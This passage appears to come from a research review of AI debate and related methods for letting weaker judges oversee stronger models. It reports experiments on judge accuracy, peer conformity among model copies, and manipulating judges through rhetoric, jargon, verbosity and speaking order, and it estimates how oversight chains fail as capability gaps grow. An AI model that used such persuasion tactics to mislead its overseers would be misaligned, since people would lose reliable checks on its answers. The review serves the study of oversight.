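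The theorem also requires well-calibrated advisers, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. It guarantees that both advisers end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. In the experiment, "high" confidence counted as 75%, so β could not fall below 0.0625, and at that value the guarantee is only 50%. The measured values were around 0.1 when an adviser chose the right answer and around 0.5 when it chose the wrong one, so the bound doesn't explain why resolution worked.

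Stronger judges changed the result. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge, resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest of the three judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. The experiment shows that telling two capable models to defend fixed positions can leave a weak judge no more accurate than chance. Because it involved no training and no reward for winning, it can't establish whether such a reward teaches models to persuade at the expense of truth.

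### Models that give way

The main objection to settling disagreement is that models may converge because they defer to each other. An answer accepted out of deference is no more likely to be true than one accepted because of rhetoric, and it leaves a judge no argument to inspect.

A measure of how often models defer to each other has to subtract the answers they change when simply asked to reconsider. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it anything new, 37% of the answers changed, so counting every changed answer as a sign of persuasion would substantially overstate persuasion.

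The copies kept the other 3,277 answers after reconsidering them. When they saw their peers' answers without the reasoning, they switched to a peer's answer in 29.3% of these cases. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Another 487 answers changed only after the copy read its peers' reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were corrections and 166 were new mistakes.

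In about half the cases where a copy was wrong and kept its answer on reconsideration, none of its peers had the right answer either, so it had nobody to learn from. When a peer did have the right answer, and after adjusting for how many peers supported the copy's own answer, copies moved towards the right answer about nine percentage points more often than they moved away from it. So they respond to more than how many peers hold an answer, but that number matters a great deal. In groups the researchers deliberately assembled, a copy with one correct peer out of four ended up right 14.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for a copy with three correct peers.

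Plausible reasoning can make a model more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. In cases chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a peer only stated it, and 87.0% of the time when the peer added a false but specific explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted wrong answers less often, but they too did so most often when given the specific explanation. When models exchange reasons, the danger of persuasion that critics see in debate therefore shifts from the judge to the other models.

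Discussion among smaller models can increase agreement while reducing accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten copies of a model for three rounds. On hard exam questions, copies of Qwen2.5 7B agreed with each other more after discussion than after rethinking alone (90.1% against 81.7%), but their joint answer was right less often (60.7% against 66.7%). Copies can also lose right answers for reasons other than conformity. On arithmetic, copies of Ministral 3 8B abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, yet they ended up agreeing less than they did without discussion, apparently because the extra text confused them.

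*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that a model is most likely to drop a correct answer when no other model shares it. Its dissent would be most useful to a supervisor in that situation, because without it no model in the group would have the right answer.

### Dissent that stays inside the model

A model may change its answer without changing anything else. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested this with two-step questions. For example, to name the country where Marie Curie was born, a model might first identify Warsaw and then Poland. The city normally doesn't appear in the conversation, so the model can't copy it. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again.

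Qwen3.5 4B gave in 8% of the time, Gemma 4 E4B 25%, Qwen3.6 27B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 90%. Ni and Zou then examined the internal activations of the models that had given in, using a tool that translates activations into the words a model is close to producing. In Qwen3.5 4B, the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 candidates 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated step did. The difference was 22 to 24 points for Qwen3.6 and Gemma, and 3 for Llama.

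Ni and Zou note that this doesn't prove the models still believed their first answer. But in Qwen3.5 4B, pushing the activations towards the original intermediate step brought back the original answer in 41% of trials, compared with 8% for an unrelated step. At least in that model, the route to the right answer was still usable while the model repeated the majority's answer.

Small choices in the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5 4B's earlier answer from it, the rate at which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%. The same change lowered Llama's rate from 90% to 71%. Unanimity in one of these discussions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each model was shown.

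Telling models to stick to their answers is not an easy fix. Hao and colleagues prompted models to be independent in the fifth of cases where they seemed most likely to switch answers. Harmful and helpful switches both became rarer, and accuracy didn't detectably change. A supervisor would have to know which answers were right to keep only the helpful switches.

### Disagreement as a place to start

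People who want to settle disagreements must first find them. Jiang and colleagues ran their procedure only where two models differed, and Hao and colleagues sent only the disputed questions to a second round. Du and colleagues noticed that copies of a model tend to give different answers when the model is unsure, and that discussion often removes the doubtful claim. In each case, disagreement shows where to focus effort, as it does when a supervisor sends disputed items to human reviewers.

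The positions differ on how much disagreement should remain at the end. All 620 of Jiang and colleagues' cases began with a visible conflict, so the supervisor knew that one adviser was wrong. After resolution with GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 cases were still in dispute. The final answer was wrong in about 229 cases, and in more than 200 of those both advisers had come to agree on the wrong answer.

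## Whether argument brings judges closer to the truth

When Jiang and colleagues had strong models debate before weak judges, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. In another experiment, people answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Much of the difference is due to information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters have information the judge lacks. When the debaters have read a document the judge can't see, the judge learns something new from every passage they quote, but debate can help a judge who already has the same facts only by showing how to weigh them.

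### Stories the judge cannot read

The first results came from two experiments with human debaters, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Neither one turn of argument nor two helped people answer hard questions about a text. Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that these were short debates without full access to the information. Debate did better once researchers gave the debaters a text and hid it from the judge.

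In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this with science fiction stories and 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote, including short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Nobody could know the answers from general knowledge, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

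The judge also decided when to stop, and earned a score that rewarded both accuracy and speed:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising p from 80% to 85% adds about 0.09 to the score, which is more than the 0.05 deducted for each extra round. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds slightly less than 0.05, so a judge who is already 95% sure should stop.

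The usual comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The debates revealed only 61% as much of the story as the consultancies did, so the judges can't have done better by seeing more of it. More likely, the opponents drew attention to passages that a lone consultant would have left out.

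In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have caught. In consultancy, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. But when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, they found no difference between the two methods.

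A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI debaters. The study used the same collection of stories, and a program checked every quotation against the text. Each debater was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one a second model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

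| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| AI model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap between a judge with no information and one with the full story. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy, which is surprising because it should have let them pursue whatever they were unsure about.

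Khan and colleagues also tested the central claim in the case for debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They ranked debaters' persuasiveness by how often they won, which requires no answer key. Debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges therefore became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. In contrast, persuasiveness helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

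This is some of the best evidence for debate, but Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence for the theory. They made debaters more persuasive by choosing among finished arguments rather than by training the models to win, and a trained debater may find weaknesses in the judge that this method misses. The result also depends on the quotation checker. Without it, a debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to find out. To get the same benefit elsewhere, a supervisor needs a substitute for the checker, such as trusted sources, experimental data or a program that runs the disputed calculation.

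### When there is no hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a much wider range of tasks, many of them without a hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on those tasks didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

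Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant is wrong half the time. Most people who consult an AI system know that it is usually right and could accept its answer. For them, debate is worthwhile only if it leads to more accurate judgments than accepting the AI's answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 192 people who were not experts in the subjects. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could then discuss each question with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

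On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its direct answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. Reading both arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and participants who had read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments made people more discerning or just more sceptical. Those participants also did slightly worse than the others on a measure that takes stated confidence into account.

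Judges can also have knowledge that the model lacks. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suggest that people working with the chatbot did better because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy requires no skill in judging arguments, and it stops working once the model can answer every question its supervisor can.

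### Judges who have already made up their minds

A judge in the story experiments has no reason to prefer either answer. But on many important questions, people start with a firm opinion and may accept a bad argument because it supports that opinion.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied this with claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They picked 68 judges from a pool of 650 people. Of these, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could question the two copies but couldn't open the sources.

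The table gives accuracy before and after each session, in per cent.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptics | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so the difference between them came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

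Consultancy was harmful when the consultant was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Hearing an opposing argument seems to have protected judges from being persuaded to abandon the right answer.

The order of the sessions and the choice of judges also bias the comparison between the methods toward debate. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful. This selection doesn't explain the seven-point rise during the debates, but less thoughtful judges might have gained less.

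Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one session. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and recruited roughly equal numbers of participants with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judges, but the debaters knew far more about the subjects.

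Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. However, the debate group happened to start about ten points lower, and some of its gain may have occurred because people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again. The gap of about nine points between the groups' final accuracy is perhaps a fairer guide to the size of the benefit. Each comparison also uses only a fraction of the study's 507 human judgements, which are spread over five experimental conditions.

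Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether a debate changes what people believe about the wider subject. For example, a participant might think that supersonic airliners never existed. The models would debate American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s, and the participant would then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected the mistaken belief, the participant should answer correctly.

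Accuracy on such related questions was 58.4% after the debate, up from 50.6% on the earlier ones, but this was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The paper still suggests that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was nearly the same as on the questions the models had debated. But the margin of error on that difference runs from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

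### AI judges

If developers used debate for training, AI models would have to judge most of the debates, so Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. They tested each model without added instructions, and then with instructions that gave it a belief about the subject, correct in half the cases and incorrect in the other half. The table shows the judges' percentage accuracy before and after debate.

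| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant, all of them gains: GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The results were worse for much smaller models. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% by the end of the debate, about what guessing would give.

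Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues assigned them beliefs, accuracy began near 50% because the instructions gave half the judges a false belief. The instructions also told judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may only have been following its assigned role. The right-hand column is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about stubborn human judges.

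Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8% after debate, about the same as their human participants. It reached 78.5% when it took on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew those details. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.7%, 19 points higher than with a consultant.

The same researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the results don't show whether debate would help people with strong opinions about the climate. As with COVID-19, consultants could raise or lower a judge's accuracy considerably, depending on whether the consultant was right. Debate had smaller but more consistent effects, though GPT-4o was still sensitive to whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

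### Rhetoric and speaking order

Debaters may also win for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with detective stories whose culprit is known. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using the same pool of facts. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose between the two suspects.

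The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: return to information from the opening, so that the judge's first impression dominates.
- Verbosity: make the case longer and add a further supporting reason.
- Fallacies: include faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: use technical or legal language that adds nothing to the argument.

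They sometimes did this for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the other side, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Across all four methods, the manipulated side's win rate rose by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, and the study gives no reason to think one works better than another.

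Liu and colleagues first screened the debates with six AI models. They kept a manipulated version only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on rhetoric that had already worked on some judge, and an average use of jargon or verbosity would probably have a smaller effect. Screening is a fair way to look for a vulnerability, since training would also favor whatever had worked on a judge before.

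Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but only 30% identified it. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have named the side they had already decided against. It isn't clear that a warning in advance would help.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier to solve. If both orders had about the same number of judges, overall accuracy was around 52%, so these debates did little to lead people to the culprit, whatever caused the difference.

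### Whether a jury does better

One possible remedy is to use several judges, whose individual biases might cancel out. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit any one judge's errors. Carro and colleagues took up this argument and compared simple votes, votes weighted by each judge's confidence, and discussion among the judges.

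The study's largest gains from debate were in the accuracy of human judges' combined votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards, and accuracy with votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But these gains of nearly 20 points mostly reflect a low starting point. Before the debate, fewer than half of the judges were right in some of the data, and Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority vote in such a group will be less accurate than its average member.

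A better test of voting is to compare the jury with its own members. After debate, individual judges were right about 61% of the time. A simple vote raised that by only one or two percentage points, and a weighted vote by about four. Three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would reach a correct majority 66.7% of the time. Simple votes did worse than this, as one would expect if judges who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues obtained the jury results by regrouping verdicts from their other experiments, not by running a separate trial of juries.

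Human judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate (62.2%) than after reading it (63.0%). In groups of one person and two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forcing AI judges to agree made them less accurate. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each copy with an assigned belief, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the jury had to reach a consensus. Most of the loss came from juries in which two of the three judges started with the correct belief. These juries were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% afterwards, so one mistaken judge could lead a correct majority to the wrong answer. Voting was more accurate than forced consensus, but not significantly more accurate than the judges' answers before the debate.

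Discussion helped juries made up of different models. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries of seven judges drawn from five models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in juries of seven Claude copies. In the uniform juries, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed juries, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A correct minority could therefore persuade the other judges, provided the jury mixed different models.

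The diverse judges also had different demographic backgrounds written into their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds made the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven produced no significant improvement under any method that Carro and colleagues tested at both sizes.

### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Developers care most about judges that are weaker than the debaters, and about what happens as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They treated a debate as a contest between the judge, who wins by choosing the right answer, and the debaters. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, then

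probability that the judge succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

Equal ratings give the judge a 50% chance. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a deficit of 200 gives about 24%.

The researchers used each model's results to calculate separate ratings for it as a judge and as a debater. They compared these with its general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They could then fit a line for each role, showing how much better models become at it as their general rating rises. In principle, each line is flat for models too weak to do the task at all, then slopes upwards, and becomes flat again once the task is too easy to separate the strongest models.

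On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because in debate a stronger opponent offsets a stronger speaker. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, and on the fourth, neither skill changed much. These results suggest that improving judges helps even when debaters also improve. Khan and colleagues likewise found that more capable AI judges were more accurate with debaters of every strength.

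The estimates for large gaps are much less encouraging. Engels and colleagues imagined a chain in which a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted judge of a stronger model still. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so two steps that each work 72% of the time would both work about 52% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points between the first judge and the final model, they estimate that debate with the best number of steps would succeed 51.7% of the time, only slightly more often than a judge who picked a side at random in a single debate. The rate falls towards 50% as the gap grows further.

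These figures come from lines fitted to a small experiment, with 20 questions from each set, rather than from an actual chain. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the experiment did not test a gap of 400. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but if a judge wrongly approves a model at one step, that model might be a biased judge at the next. The experiment instructed models to debate but did not train them to win, so the flat line for debaters may not stay flat after training.

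### Which judges gain

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. If they know nearly the same things, the debate adds little, and if the judge is far weaker, it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Their results with AI judges roughly fit this. GPT-5.2 gained from debate, but Claude Sonnet 4, which is close to the debating model in ability, and Gemma, which is far below it, did not. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge.

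Human judges fit this pattern less well. On most subjects in the study they knew less than any of the large AI judges, yet they gained more from debate, possibly because they could follow an argument even without knowing the facts. A small model like Gemma lacks both the facts and that ability. If so, to benefit from debate a judge must not know the answer but must be able to weigh the reasons for it, and a single scale of ability can't capture both. Consistent with this explanation, judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

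The case for debate is therefore strongest when the judge is a person who doesn't know the answer, the debaters know it and are equally matched, and an independent check can confirm the evidence they cite. An AI judge first needs to be tested on questions with known answers, because its general ability is a poor guide to whether debate will help or mislead it.

Even a suitable judge shouldn't have to rule on every question. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence in the experiments with hidden stories, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. With Carro and colleagues' harder mix of prior beliefs, the same threshold raised accuracy only from 61.3% to 74.0%. The kind of evidence a judge attends to may also matter. Among the participants in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical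 evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate.

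## Whether conflict adds anything beyond more computation

When argument between models improves a verdict, the cause may be the extra computation rather than the conflict. Three models that answer a question and then discuss it for two rounds write nine answers in total, and one model that wrote nine answers would probably also do better than one that wrote a single answer. The usual control is therefore self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. When there is a judge, a fair control uses the extra computation for something other than an opponent.

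### Discussion against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared multi-agent debate with a majority vote among the same models before any discussion. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests in subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
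| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds, each copy reads all the others | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds, each copy reads all the others | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds, each copy reads only some of the others | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Two rounds, one copy combines the answers | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Discussion lost to the vote despite using three times as many answers (15 for two rounds of discussion, five for the vote). Most of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and two rounds of discussion scored 76.0%, below the 81.4% for a single answer. On the other six tests, Qwen's averages are almost identical (73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for discussion). Llama's average without arithmetic is still higher for the vote (69.7%) than for discussion (67.2%).

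### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, each copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three copies give the right answer and two the wrong one, which raises each copy's weights to 6 and 4 and leaves its belief in the right answer at 60%. If all five are right, that belief rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%, but the average across all possible outcomes is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that each copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning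 that its expected next value equals its current value, so in this model discussion doesn't raise expected accuracy.

Discussion can make the final vote slightly less accurate. In the example, the vote's accuracy falls from 68.3% before discussion to 66.7% after one round, because every copy has been influenced by the same first answers, which may be right or wrong by chance. The copies have produced ten answers by then, and a vote of just nine independent answers would be right 73.3% of the time.

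Voting becomes more accurate as the group grows, as in Condorcet's theorem, but here the right answer only has to be the most likely one, even if its probability is below a half. The bound is loose. When there are four options and the right answer leads by 20 percentage points, it applies only to groups of more than 100, and Choi and colleagues needed a separate result for small groups.

The martingale follows from how the copies update their weights, which is also its weakest assumption. The copies count each other's answers and ignore the reasons, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o showed that real models do somewhat better. Choi and colleagues also improved on ordinary discussion by giving correct answers more influence than misleading ones, but this requires some indication of which answers are correct.

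### Equal budgets

Experiments in 2026 matched computing budgets more closely. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in groups of three, with each group producing nine answers over three rounds. Discussion corrected more mistakes than it introduced, and it beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, and on the common-sense questions the vote led by 2.3 points.

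Even when discussion and voting use the same number of answers, discussion takes more computation because the models must also read each other's answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) limits the number of tokens, so reading other models' answers leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Voting matched or beat discussion in 93% of 980 comparisons, and discussion had a statistically significant lead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest when the limit was tight and nearly disappeared when it was generous.

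*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes two other studies with matched budgets. In one, a single call to a model did at least as well as five multi-agent designs on questions that required several steps, unless the supplied material was heavily corrupted. In the other, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. That study also found that no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. Switching to a larger model is good advice for most users, but someone supervising the largest model available doesn't have that option.

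*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly better than voting on average, because its gains on many questions were largely cancelled by losses on others. The researchers tried to use the pattern of three initial votes to select only the questions where debate would help. This method could identify questions where debate was safe, but not those where it was useful.

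Models can do much worse when they discuss a problem than when they reconsider it alone. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had copies of Ministral 3 8B discuss difficult arithmetic, accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 24.7% for a single answer and 48.3% when each copy reconsidered its work alone. The discussion also used more than twice as many tokens.

### Adding a critic for a weaker judge

These comparisons concern groups that produce an answer together. A judge checking a stronger model's answer has a different problem, which another vote may not solve. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model must work out the rule behind a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers knew which solutions were correct, but the judges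 did not.

In this form of debate, a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. After two rounds, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer always defends its own solution, so it is a fairer baseline than a consultant that is wrong half the time.

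Elasky and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is 41%. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. The mathematics results come from a June 2026 expansion of the study.

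| Proposer and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
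| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the first five pairings, by 14 to 16 points, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three where debate won, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and judges did not reject many more correct ones. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than accepting more correct ones, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for writing it. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain on programming fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points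 because consultancy improved.

On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than when it saw the solution without any argument. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore mostly reflects how much one-sided advocacy lowered the judge's score.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains on programming. Adding a second independent consultant changed the larger Qwen pair's score by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and lowered the smaller pair's by 5.6. Elasky and colleagues didn't run this control on the puzzles. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three pairings that gained, and the judges gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. A solution and one critique therefore helped more than a solution followed by two speeches in its defence. The benefit that remains after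 a fair comparison comes from having a strong model check the work once.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because all five proposers were. In the two pairings without gains, the critic was about as good as a judge who saw only the solution, so it had little to add.

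The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, for example, the judge can test that by working through the program. The researchers measured this in transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict. In debate, judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking in 91% to 100% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's from 67% to 53%.

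Because both conditions held in three pairings and failed in the other two, the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. A better test would give a careless judge an excellent critic. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits five pairings, and recommend measuring both conditions on the intended task before using debate to provide rewards.

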